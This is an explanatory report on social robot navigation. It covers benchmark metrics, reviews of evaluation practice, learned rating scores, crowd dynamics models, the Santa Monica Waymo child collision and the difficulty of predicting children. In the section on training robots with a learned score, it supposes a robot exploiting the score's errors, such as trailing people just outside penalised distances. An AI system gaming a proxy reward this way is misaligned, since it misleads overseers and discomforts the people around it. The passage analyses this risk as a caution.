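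In the iGibson challenge, a robot had to reach a target in a home without hitting anyone. Personal space compliance is the share of the trip that the robot spends at least 0.5 m from everyone. A robot that stops in a doorway, 0.6 m from a person who wants to come through, would count as fully compliant while it stands there.

No benchmark suite has become the standard, so there is no agreed best score. Of the nine benchmarks that Francis and colleagues compared, only iGibson (in 2021) and SEANavBench (in 2022) had a public ranking.

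For a more recent comparison in *Social robot navigation*, Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025) ran existing planners through simulated corridors, doorways and intersections. Many learned planners did better than hand-designed ones in situations that require coordination, such as doorways. End-to-end models, which turn raw sensor data directly into movement, did particularly well. Learned planners had struggled to beat the stop-and-go robot in the circular space that Mavrogiannis and colleagues used. That may be partly because those planners were older, but the task may also matter. Two parties at a doorway have to settle who goes first, while in an open space they can usually go around each other.

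### Eight principles, few measures

Francis and colleagues divide good social navigation into eight principles. The right-hand column shows the best measure available for each:

| Principle | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | Collisions and lowest time to collision, for physical harm |
| Comfort | Questionnaires (distance and smoothness are weak substitutes) |
| Legibility | How often observers correctly predict the robot's next move |
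| Politeness | Ratings from the people it passes |
| Social competency (following norms) | How often it keeps to a known custom, such as a passing side |
| Understanding other agents | Forecast error, or the time other people take to reach their goals |
| Proactivity | Whether it resolves a staged deadlock, for example at a doorway |
| Contextual appropriateness | None of its own, since context sets the weights of the other seven |

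Only physical safety has a measure that software can calculate and that most people would accept. Testing legibility requires human observers. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watched ten clips of a robot, each about ten seconds long. After each clip, they chose what the robot would do next from options such as turning left, stopping or letting the pedestrian go first. They also rated how confident they were and how much they trusted the robot.

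Francis and colleagues recommend 19 calculated scores for general use, and none of them directly measures legibility or politeness. Some even penalise politeness. Success weighted by path length, for example, is

SPL = S × L ÷ max(L, P)

where S is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest path and P is the length of the path it took. Suppose two people stand talking on the shortest path, which is 10 m long. A robot that goes round them travels 12 m and scores 0.83, while a robot that drives between them scores 1. *Bi3* (2026), which presents recordings of people around two types of robot in two cultures, gives a similar warning that an efficient path can be a sign of an uncooperative robot.

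### What 85 papers reported

Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025), in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking*, checked how researchers test new navigation algorithms in practice. They searched one engineering database for work published between January 2020 and July 2025 and analysed 85 papers. (The exclusions they list would leave 78, but a difference of seven papers wouldn't change the picture.)

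Of the 85 papers, 53 compared their algorithm with another using calculated metrics. The most common metrics were success, travel time, collisions and path length. The reviewers class none of these as social. Only 46 papers used any social metric, most often the minimum distance to people, the time spent inside personal space or a penalty for being there, or estimated collision risk. These social metrics all depend on where bodies are rather than on what anyone thought. About half of the papers that used metrics gave no reason for their choice.

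The algorithms used for comparison were mostly old. ORCA and the social force model were among the most common, and only one algorithm dated from after 2020. This makes some of the reported improvements hard to interpret. In a crowd of simulated ORCA pedestrians, even a robot that cannot see the pedestrians can move faster than one using ORCA, so beating ORCA there is weak evidence of social skill.

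Sixteen papers reported surveys of people who had met the robot, and only six of those papers included another team's algorithm for comparison. So in more than nine out of ten papers, nobody asked people whether they preferred the new robot to an existing alternative.

Twenty-six papers claimed that their algorithms outperformed rivals. Of these, 22 used at most two metrics or at most two rival algorithms. With more of either, it is harder to outperform every rival on every metric, because a robot that keeps its distance from people usually takes longer. Eighteen papers acknowledged such trade-offs.

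### Learning a score from people's ratings

Surveys are expensive, but simple metrics miss much of what people care about. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) looks for combinations of calculated metrics that track survey answers. Other researchers train software to predict the answers. In an early example, *SocNav1* (2019), Manso, Núñez and colleagues collected 9,280 samples for learning how much discomfort a robot's presence would cause. They warned that contributors often disagree about the same scene.

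Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, had people rate a robot during the encounter. Sixty participants wore virtual-reality headsets and followed the robot through a simulated warehouse. The robot alternated between 40 seconds of efficient driving and 20 seconds of either spinning on the spot or going the wrong way. The simulation paused regularly so that participants could rate how competent, surprising and clear the robot had been, from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset is called SEAN TOGETHER.

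The researchers then tested whether someone else could guess these ratings from the preceding eight seconds. Some observers saw only an animation of the participant's face. Others saw a plan view with everyone's movements, the participant's gaze direction, the obstacles and the robot's destination. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, received the same information. These are the average errors for competence, in points:

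| Information | Human observers | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| Movement and surroundings | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Human observers who saw only the face judged competence essentially no better than random guesses, which missed by about 1.75 points. Movement in context was far more informative, and adding the face helped only slightly. This helps designers because robots can track bodies more easily than expressions.

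Exact ratings remained hard to predict. For participants left out of the training data, the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.25. It rose to 0.62 when the task was just to separate poor ratings from the rest, partly because there were two options instead of five. In a trial with a real robot and 45 passers-by at Yale, software trained on the virtual data scored 0.56 on this two-option task for ratings of competence, but results varied widely from person to person.

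The robot's mistakes were also obvious, and software that can detect that people think poorly of a spinning robot may not detect when one passes slightly too close. The random forest did worse than human observers mainly when the robot changed behaviour partway through or when people did something unusual, such as getting in its way.

*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) introduces SN26, a score for whole journeys. Raters watched overhead videos, most of them simulated, and scored each on a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). Each video came with a task, because a robot looking for a fire extinguisher may reasonably drive faster than one carrying samples of a deadly virus. A neural network learned to predict the ratings from the robot's movement, several standard metrics and a language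 model's estimates of how urgent or risky the task was.

The table shows how closely SN26 and some of the usual metrics matched the ratings on journeys held back from training. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores.

| Score | Correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
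| Reached the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Lowest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Minimum distance, a popular metric in the 85 papers, did much better on rank correlation. This is probably because an extra half-metre matters a lot when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is 4 m away.

SN26 had an advantage over the other metrics because it combined many of them and had learned from the same group of raters. That group was small and selected for agreement. The researchers collected ratings from 49 people but used only the 4,402 ratings from 22 of them. They dropped people who skipped control questions, gave inconsistent answers or differed too much from the average. Dropping careless raters makes sense, but the last rule could exclude someone who consistently wants robots to keep further away than most people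 do.

The task description contributed little to accuracy. Removing the estimates of urgency and preferred speed raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing the collision data raised it to 0.190. SN26 still responded to context in further tests, giving slow robots very low scores when there was a fire. But its accuracy came mostly from data on whether robots bumped into people, crowded them or failed to arrive, all of which people dislike.

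### Training a robot on the score

Researchers have mainly used predicted ratings to evaluate robots, according to *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026). *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) also uses predictions, based on the SEAN TOGETHER ratings, to change a robot's behaviour when a person is likely to think it incompetent. It counts the neutral rating of 3 as low, whereas Zhang and colleagues grouped it with the good ratings, so a robot rated 3 would need to change by the paper's standard but not by theirs.

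Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest training robots to maximise a learned score, though they leave this to later work. A robot trained this way may choose paths that the score overrates. Suppose people would rate every available path 0.5, and the score's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. (SN26's typical error was about 0.21 against single ratings and 0.07 against the average of several people's ratings.) If the robot picks the highest-scoring of 10 paths, that path will score about 0.65 on average, even though people would rate it 0.5. If it picks from 1,000 paths, the average will be about 0.82.

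A score's real errors are not random, so a robot in training can find an error that raises its score and repeat the behaviour. SN26 counts intrusions at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m. A robot might learn to follow people at 0.85 m, just outside the largest of these distances. Few people would like this, but the score might not penalise it if the rated videos contained little of this behaviour.

The obvious safeguard is to show the trained robot's behaviour to new raters and retrain the rating software on their answers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a robot could ask people directly when the predicted rating is low or changes sharply. This would catch predictions that are too low. But a robot that exploits the software's errors gets high predicted ratings, so it would also have to ask when the predicted rating is high.

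## What happens to intention inference in a crowd?

A robot can infer a person's destination because her steps depend on where she is going. In a crowd, her steps also depend on the people around her, who limit where she can step.

In the earlier example of the lobby with two exits, each straight step multiplied the odds for exit A by 2.7. Now suppose the lobby is busy and the people around her dictate some of her steps. Half of those steps go straight and half go left, whichever exit she wants. The robot can't tell which steps she chose freely.

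| Share of steps dictated by neighbours | Probability of A after three straight steps | Straight steps needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 7 |
| 80% | 64% | 16 |
| 95% | 53% | 64 |

Sixteen steps cover about 11 m, and she may have left the lobby by then. The table also assumes that the software correctly accounts for how many of her steps her neighbours determine. If it still uses the model for an empty lobby, it will assign A a probability of 95% after three steps that she had no choice about.

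### The social force model

To correct for neighbours, the software needs a model of what they do to a walker. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, add up the influences on her as a physicist adds up forces:

change in velocity per second = (v₀e − v)/T + people + walls + attractions + chance

- **(v₀e − v)/T** draws her towards the velocity she wants. Her preferred speed is v₀ (1.34 m/s on average), e is the direction of her goal, v is her present velocity, and T is how quickly she corrects a difference (0.5 s). From a standstill, she accelerates at 1.34 ÷ 0.5 = 2.7 m/s².
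- **People** repel her, more strongly the closer they are. With Helbing and Molnár's values, someone standing d metres away contributes 7 × exp(−d/0.3) m/s², which is 0.25 at 1 m and 1.3 at half a metre. For someone walking, the repulsion stretches forward to leave room for the next step. People outside her 200° field of view count half.
- **Walls** repel her in the same way, but over a shorter range.
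- **Attractions** such as friends, street performers and shop windows draw her in, usually less and less as her interest fades.
- **Chance** covers ties, such as whether to pass a pillar on the left or the right, and departures from habit.

The "forces" stand for her own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, and nobody is physically pushing her.

Her destination appears only in the first term, which is zero once she is walking at the velocity she wants. From then on, only the other terms in the equation can start a change in her path. A robot that treats each turn as evidence of her destination will therefore often mistake the effect of a neighbour for a sign of where she is going.

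### Lanes that nobody plans

Helbing and Molnár simulated a walkway 10 m wide and 50 m long, where people entered from both ends at random positions. Above a certain density, people walking in the same direction formed lanes, with four in the illustrated example. At 0.3 people per square metre, each extra 2.8 m of width added about one lane.

Lanes form even though the equation has no term for them. At this density, with half the people going each way and bodies 0.6 m across, a walker in a random mixture meets someone on a collision course about every two seconds. Each encounter pushes her sideways. Eventually she ends up behind someone going her way, and she stays there because oncoming people have already moved aside and little pushes her out again.

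A similar pattern appeared in simulations of people passing through a narrow door in opposite directions. Once one person got through, others going the same way followed easily, while people on the far side had to wait. Eventually the pressure of those waiting stopped the stream, and the direction reversed. A robot watching someone stand still beside the door might conclude that she isn't going through it, when she is only waiting for her turn.

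Inverse reinforcement learning can make this mistake too. If a designer included "distance from the nearest lane" as a feature, the software would probably infer that people value staying in lane, although none of Helbing and Molnár's simulated walkers had that preference.

Lanes in real crowds also depend on people wandering a little. In *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians* (2024), Tomaru, Nishiyama and colleagues had two groups of 24 people walk through each other 20 times normally and 20 times in step with a metronome. With the metronome, people walked straighter, formed more and narrower lanes, and had shorter times to collision with oncoming walkers. The researchers think stepping in time restricted the sideways exploration people use to form stable lanes. So when someone in a crowd steps to the left, they may just be looking for space.

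### Time to collision instead of distance

The original social force model is based mainly on distance. In *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014) tested whether distance is the right quantity, using 1,146 recorded paths from fairly open outdoor spaces and 354 from dense crowds passing through bottlenecks.

Researchers counted how often two pedestrians were a given distance apart and divided this by how often it would happen if people ignored each other, which they estimated by pairing people who had crossed the scene at different times. A low ratio means people avoid that distance. The ratio at a given distance varied greatly with how fast the two were approaching each other. When the researchers sorted the pairs by time to collision instead, the ratio followed the same curve for all approach speeds.

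They then converted the ratio into an "interaction energy", which is higher for situations that people avoid more:

E(τ) = (k/τ²) × exp(−τ/τ₀)

Here τ is the time to collision, k sets the units, and τ₀ is about 3 seconds. Halving τ multiplies the first factor by four. The second factor, the long-range cut-off, also grows as τ shrinks, so going from 2 seconds to 1 multiplies the energy by 5.6. If pairs 2 seconds from colliding occurred 80% as often as chance would predict, pairs 1 second from colliding would occur only 29% as often as chance would predict.

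In simulations, this law produced lanes, slowdowns and jams at exits. A later, purely distance-based version of the social force model did not reproduce the pattern in the recordings. However, the law was fitted to only two collections of data, which is limited support for calling it "universal", and the conversion to energy assumes that the crowd is in a steady state. Karamouzas and colleagues say that the law may not be enough for extremely dense crowds, where people have no time to react.

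The range over which people visibly reacted shrank with density, from about 2.4 seconds outdoors (0.27 people per square metre) to 1.4 seconds in the bottlenecks (2.5 people per square metre). The researchers attribute this to screening, in which a person's nearest neighbours hide the effect of anyone further away. The standard 4.8-second forecast is more than three times the bottleneck range, so a predictor there has to forecast reactions to people who will themselves have reacted to others by then.

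### Phone users at the front

Both models describe how people move but not what they perceive. To test whether people actively anticipate each other, Murakami and colleagues (2021) distracted some of them. *Experiments show distracted pedestrians can slow people behind them* (2021) describes how two groups of 27 volunteers walked towards each other while a camera filmed from above. In some runs, certain volunteers had to use a smartphone as they walked.

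Phone users at the front of a group disrupted lane formation and slowed the crowd, while those further back had little or no effect. A later report, *A cognitive framework to understand pedestrian crowd behavior based on mutual anticipation* (Murakami, 2023), concludes that interfering with anticipation made the crowd slower to organize and reduced its flow.

The difference between front and back is the most informative result. People at the front have to settle with a stranger who goes which way, which requires each to read the other. Those behind can follow the person ahead, and a phone user can apparently do that well enough. However, someone looking at a phone also sees less of where others are, so the experiment can't fully separate reading intentions from watching positions. Work on pairs of walkers supports the explanation based on reading intentions. *Quantifying mutual hesitation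 and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) describes the hesitation that occurs when two people wrongly anticipate which side the other means to take.

A robot at the front of a stream of pedestrians is in much the same position as the phone user. If oncoming people can't tell which way it is going, it may break up a lane that dozens of people would have used. A robot further back can cause less disruption.

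### When too many directions mix

Lanes form only when people walk in two main directions. Bacik, Sobota and colleagues (2025), in *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, calculated how much people's directions can vary before lanes stop forming. Their theory assumes that people walk straight ahead except when a possible collision delays them or shifts them sideways. They added a faint lane pattern to an evenly mixed crowd and calculated whether the pattern would grow or fade. It grew when the standard deviation of directions within each of the two opposing streams was below about 13°.

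They tested this with 83 volunteers in one session and 70 in another. People crossed an 8 by 6 m area from one of five gates at one end to an assigned gate at the other. Five scenarios varied how diagonal the routes were. Over 45 trials, order declined as the routes spread out and disappeared at a spread of about 16°. On this floor, someone who leaves two gates to the side of where she entered walks at about 17° to the straight route, so ordinary diagonal walking is enough to break up the lanes. People in the disordered crowd walked about 30% more slowly than people in lanes.

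The crowd became disordered even though its density rarely exceeded 0.4 people per square metre, which left plenty of open space. A robot that only counts the people around it would miss this change, so it also needs to measure how widely their directions vary.

Walking speed is also misleading. In *Analysis and modelling of macroscopic and microscopic dynamics of a pedestrian cross-flow* (2021), the most common speed in two crossing streams of people fell from about 1.4 m/s to 0.6 m/s as the starting density rose from 0.25 to 2 people per square metre. Someone walking at 0.6 m/s in the denser crowd is probably in just as much of a hurry, but software that estimates β or preferred speed from her pace would infer that she is less hurried.

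### Packed crowds

*Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2025) reviews models of pedestrians and finds that those based on pairs of people avoiding each other work fairly well at low and medium densities. In dense crowds, people are pressed together, and their movement depends on contact forces and the effort to stay upright rather than on avoidance. Flat shapes such as circles also become inadequate, because they can't represent leaning, pushing or falling. This report's examples use discs with a radius of 0.3 m, which can't fit without overlapping at more than 3.2 per square metre.

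Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, measured how crowds move above that density. They filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four years, as more than 5,000 people filled a square about 50 m by 20 m. The average density rose steadily to nearly 6 people per square metre, with up to 9 in places.

At 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, the motion changed abruptly. Groups of hundreds of people began to move together in rough circles without any signal, taking about 18 seconds per turn. Some groups went clockwise and others anticlockwise. The time per turn depended on the size of the space, and when security staff split the crowd in two, both halves moved faster. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of motion in footage from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, where the density was about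 8 people per square metre.

They reproduced these oscillations with a mechanical model that makes no assumptions about individual behaviour. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) reports similar circles, lasting about 12 seconds, in a simulation where people repeatedly lose and regain their balance. In both explanations, people move in circles without intending to.

A person's heading here turns through 360° every 18 seconds, so a robot's goal inference would rate each exit as the most likely goal in turn. A constant-velocity forecast would have her heading wrong by 96° after 4.8 seconds. She may well want to leave by a particular street, but her movement no longer indicates which one.

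Gu and colleagues suggest that cameras would be better used to detect the oscillation. They can do this while people are still moving by less than the width of a body, and without tracking anyone. An operator could therefore get a warning and keep robots away before the movement becomes dangerous.

### Friends, families and hidden people

Some people in a crowd are walking together, and time to collision handles this well. Two friends walking side by side at the same velocity will never collide, so the power law does not push them apart. The distance-based model would, so it needs an added attraction between friends.

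Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe planners that cluster pedestrians into groups and treat each group as a unit. This gives the robot fewer things to forecast and makes it less likely to drive between a parent and child. Grouping can also sharpen the estimate of where a group is going, though less than it might seem. If two friends each take three straight steps towards exit A and the software counts all six as independent evidence, its estimate that they are heading there rises from 95% to 99.8%. But if one friend is following the other, the follower's steps add no information and the estimate should stay at 95%.

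Strangers in a lane also walk close together at the same velocity, so a robot could easily mistake them for a group. Signals such as talking or holding hands would help it tell groups from strangers. Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that explicit coordination, such as gesturing for someone to pass, is rare in sparse spaces and common in dense crowds. A wave can reveal more about someone's intentions than several seconds of her path, but software that receives only positions cannot detect it.

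The robot also has to see people to infer their intentions. If people half a metre wide stand at random, the chance of a clear line of sight is roughly exp(−density × 0.5 × distance). For someone 4 m away, that is 55% at 0.3 people per square metre and 14% at 1 person per square metre. This is less serious than it sounds, because the people a robot can see are mostly the ones whose movements matter next. But because it misses hidden people, the robot will tend to underestimate density just when the crowd is getting dangerous.

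Bacik and colleagues filmed crowds from overhead, and Gu and colleagues filmed them from surrounding buildings. A robot would need a similar view to act on their thresholds, for example from a building's fixed cameras.

### When to follow and when to stay out

These results suggest that a robot should infer different things at different densities:

| People per square metre | What mostly explains movement | What to estimate | What to do |
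| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | Each person's goal | Destinations and passing sides | Plan its own route |
| 0.3 to 1 | Neighbours | Direction, speed and spread of each stream | Follow a stream going its way, or wait at the edge |
| 1 to 4 | Nearest neighbours, then contact | Density, and whether it is rising | Stay out, or leave with the flow |
| Above 4 | Contact forces | Motion of the crowd as a whole | Be somewhere else |

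Only the last boundary is a measured transition. The first is roughly where lanes appear in the studies above, and the second takes into account the cafeteria trials, in which the best planner matched human operators only up to 0.8 people per square metre. Densities of 0.3, 1 and 4 people per square metre mean about 4, 13 and 50 people within 2 m of the robot.

Following a stream of people makes inference much easier. The robot only needs to infer whether the person ahead will keep going its way for the next few metres and whether she is about to stop, not her final destination. But it has to keep up. Many of the robots in earlier sections moved at about 0.3 m/s. In a lane of people walking at 1.3 m/s, a robot that slow would do better to keep to the edge, because people behind it could pass only by stepping into oncoming traffic.

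A fixed rule about which side to pass on can also backfire. According to Science News Explores' *Math explains why dense crowds form surprisingly orderly lines*, telling everyone to pass on the right disturbs the lanes that form when two crowds cross and slows everybody down. A robot that keeps to its usual side against an established lane would probably cause similar disruption on a smaller scale.

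Above 1 person per square metre, the usual fallback of stopping becomes risky. A robot that freezes in a sparse lobby is only a nuisance, but people in a packed crowd can't see the floor or choose where they are pushed, so they may fall over it. Chatagnon and colleagues cite an analysis of witness statements from the Love Parade that found 32 references to falling. At 4 people per square metre, each person has a quarter of a square metre of floor, and a robot the size of one of our discs would take up slightly more than that.

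### H2INT and the meaning of "dense"

Newer planners try to handle crowds in which only some people give way. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, train a robot by reinforcement learning among simulated pedestrians who follow ORCA. Each pedestrian who could see the robot has some probability of reacting to it, and the robot has to infer who is reacting from their positions over time. The crowd is cooperative at the start of training and gradually becomes less so.

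This is a sensible compromise between training the robot among simulated people who always make way for it and among ones who never notice it.

In the hardest tests, nobody reacted to the robot at all. These are the shares of 500 runs in which it reached its goal without a collision:

| Simulated pedestrians | H2INT | Best other learned planner | ORCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 93% |
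| 20 | 95% | 89% | 69% |
| 30 | 88% | 70% | 43% |

With 20 pedestrians who were likely to react, H2INT succeeded in 99% of runs and ORCA in 97%, so H2INT's advantage over ORCA comes mainly from handling people who don't make room. H2INT also succeeded in at least 91% of runs with 30 partly responsive pedestrians in layouts it had not trained on.

The evidence from real people is much more limited. Shen and colleagues put the software on a robot with a lidar in an indoor exhibition venue and illustrate one run, in which the robot reached its goal without hitting any of the people walking there. They report no success rate, crowd density or comparison with another planner for the venue, and say that quantitative field studies are still needed.

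Their simulated robots typically drove between 16 and 24 m to cross the circle. If the circle was about 16 m wide, 30 pedestrians would give an average density of 0.15 per square metre, with more crowding in the middle, where their paths meet. The simulated tests of iCrowdNav, another 2026 system, went up to 0.2 per square metre. The crowd in Pamplona was at least 20 times as dense as either simulated crowd when it began to move in circles.

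## Why are children hard to predict?

A child in an almost empty corridor can be as hard to predict as a person in a crowd, whose neighbours dictate many of her steps. Detection software misses children more often than adults, objects hide them more easily, their goals change quickly, and they sometimes head for the robot itself. These problems need different remedies, because a better forecast doesn't help if the camera has missed the child, and her goal can change even when the camera sees her clearly.

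### Missed by the detector

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as children or adults by their appearance, and their labels agreed closely. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between women and men was only about 1 point.

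The labels covered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall in the image and almost fully visible, so occlusion doesn't explain the gap. The height limit may even have made the gap look smaller. A 1.2 m child has to be about 30% closer to the camera than a 1.7 m adult to appear 50 pixels tall, so the test left out some distant children who would have been the hardest to find.

A robot has more than one chance to detect a child, because its camera takes many images a second. But successive images are nearly identical, so if the detector misses a girl because she is crouching or standing against her father's legs, it will probably miss her in the next image too. Suppose it misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in any single image. If the misses were independent, it would miss an adult in five images in a row 0.03% of the time and a child 1% of the time. Because they aren't, the chance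 of missing a child in all five is somewhere between 1% and 40%.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes earlier work by Brandao, who found that detectors from before deep learning also missed children more often, so the gap has persisted through at least one change of technology. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tests more recent detectors, including YOLOv12, but compares people by pose instead of age. Detectors that missed fewer people overall generally showed smaller biases, so the age gap may have narrowed too. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a heat-camera detector for young pedestrians, reports that the usual datasets don't record age, which makes this harder to check.

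### The Santa Monica collision

Even a perfect detector can't find a child behind a car. At least the head of an adult standing there is usually visible above the roof, but a child 1.2 m tall is completely hidden.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), places the collision within two blocks of the school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the notice, the girl ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV.

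The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a slightly different account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), based on video from the school and the Waymo car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it, and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). The limit there was 25 mph, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 12 m earlier.

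The rest of the account comes from Waymo, whose *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also cites its own model, in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model compares reactions in "this same situation", so it presumably starts the human driver at the same speed, but a careful driver might have been passing the queue more slowly.

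A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. By Waymo's figures, the car had room to slow from 17 to 6 mph. Since 17² − 6² = 253, a car braking equally hard from the same spot could have stopped completely from √253, or 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of her. (This ignores the fact that a slower car would have arrived slightly later, when she was in a different place.)

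NHTSA is therefore sensibly asking whether the car showed appropriate caution for a school at drop-off time. Neither agency appears to have answered that question yet. The NTSB's account is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

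### Inference without a visible person

Intention inference could not have helped until the girl emerged, because Bayes' rule compares a person's observed steps with the steps expected for each goal, and the Waymo had no steps to observe. The door she used was on the right-hand side of a southbound car, facing away from the northbound Waymo, and the Suburban stood between the door and the Waymo. A Suburban is about 1.9 m tall, so it would have hidden most adults too.

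A child can come into view too late for a car to infer where she is going. If she runs at 3 m/s and appears 1.5 m from the car's path, she reaches it in half a second. That is less time than an adult takes for one step in the lobby example, where one step raised the probability of the right exit to only 73%. Her destination would also be irrelevant by then, because she would be about to be in front of the car wherever she was going.

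Before anyone appears, software can use a prior, the probability that someone is there and about to come out. A row of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning probably contains children who are about to get out. This is an inference about what people intend, even though it isn't about any particular person.

The prior probability that a child will run out can be high enough to justify slowing down but too low to justify predicting that one will. Suppose a child runs out of one queue in 200. The software should predict that no child will appear, and it will be right 99.5% of the time. But slowing from 17 to 12 mph along a 30 m queue takes only 1.6 seconds longer. Over 200 queues, the delay totals about five and a half minutes, which is worth accepting to make a collision much gentler or avoid it altogether.

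Traffic law already contains a rule of this kind. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights whether or not they can see a child. But such a rule helps only if software follows it reliably. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's late 2025 software update stopped its cars from passing school buses, because most of the known violations happened after the company said the update was complete. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

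A pavement robot can apply the same reasoning to doorways and parked cars. If a child would come into view only half a metre ahead, and the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop in time from speeds up to about 1.1 m/s. Because the child could be hidden, this limit applies even when the pavement looks empty.

### Goals that change on the way

The lobby example assumed that a person has one goal and keeps it. Research on child development gives some reason to doubt this for young children. Davidson, Amso and colleagues (2006), in *Development of cognitive control and executive functions from 4 to 13 years*, tested 325 people, from four-year-olds to young adults, on computer tasks that sometimes required them to resist the obvious response. This was harder for young children than for adults. On difficult trials, adults slowed down to avoid mistakes, while the youngest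 children kept their pace and made more errors.

A boy who is walking to his mother and notices a pigeon faces a similar conflict, and he may chase the pigeon before he has thought about it. This is more likely because young children find it harder to ignore whatever catches their attention than because they are good at changing plans. In the same experiments, even 13-year-olds were worse than adults at switching deliberately between rules. But the experiments measured button presses in a laboratory, so it is uncertain how often this effect makes a child change direction in a shopping mall.

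We can at least calculate how a changeable goal affects a forecast. Suppose a child in the earlier lobby with two exits has some chance of switching exits between steps. The software is given this chance and has recorded three steps in a row towards exit A.

| Chance of switching at each step | Probability that A is the goal now | Probability that A is the goal five steps later |
| --- | --- | --- |
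| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 63% |
| 20% | 86% | 53% |

If a child has a 10% chance of changing her goal at each step, she changes it about every six seconds at an adult's walking pace. The robot can still tell quite well where she is going now, but its forecast for three seconds later is only a little better than a coin toss. Watching her for longer hardly helps, because her older steps may have served a goal she has since dropped. However many straight steps the robot sees, its confidence in her present goal can never exceed 94%.

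A robot that used the 1% figure for this child would estimate the later probability at 91% when it should be 63%. The robot should rely on forecasts for a shorter time and leave more room, which is easier if it can recognise erratic movement as it happens.

### A test on staged videos

If children's goals change more often, forecasts of their paths should be less accurate. A 2025 study, *Proactive Prediction of Child Pedestrian Trajectories Using Trajectory Unified Transformer (TUTR) Models*, seems at first to confirm this. Yoo, Park and colleagues extracted 1,351 paths of children from 519 videos of risky behaviour in school zones, such as jaywalking and suddenly appearing in the road. They trained a transformer to predict 12 positions from the previous 8, as in the standard test.

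The average ADE was 3.57 and the FDE was 6.45, but the paper gives no unit for either. If the unit is metres, the errors are many times larger than those usually reported for adults. If it is pixels, the real error depends on how far each child was from the camera. The researchers also tested no adults, so even with a known unit there would be no adult results from the same study for comparison.

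The videos are also re-enactments. A child who acts out running into the road has probably planned the run, whereas children in real traffic are difficult to predict because they often run without planning to. The study therefore can't show whether children are harder to predict than adults.

Sudden appearances may be the hardest behaviour to predict. ADE hardly varied, from 3.53 for walking along a driveway to 3.61 for sudden appearances. A second score, Brier-ADE, adds (1 − p)² to the error, where p is the probability the software gave to the forecast. This penalty was 0.04 for driveways and 0.60 for sudden appearances, or probabilities of roughly 80% and 23%. The software's forecasts were therefore about equally accurate in both cases, but its probabilities were a much poorer guide to which forecast to trust for sudden appearances.

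Even this result covers only children who were already in view, since the software needs eight positions before it can predict anything. A robot would have none for a child who had just stepped out from behind a car.

A convincing test of whether children are harder to predict than adults would record both groups in the same public place, measure prediction errors in metres, and include a constant-velocity forecast for each group. It would also need to report results by age, because a 12-year-old probably moves more like an adult than like a 4-year-old.

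### When the robot is the destination

Many children who see a robot want to look at it, touch it or find out what it will do, which makes the robot itself a goal. If the software's list of goals contains only exits and shops, it omits the robot, just as it omits the noticeboard in the lobby.

The error is worse than with the noticeboard because the child's goal is the robot itself, which moves. Suppose a girl walks straight at a robot that stands between her and exit A. The software infers that she is going to exit A and predicts that she will step around the robot. The robot moves aside to help her, and she turns to follow it. Her turn now looks like evidence that she is heading for another exit, and the robot's next evasive move may produce another wrong inference.

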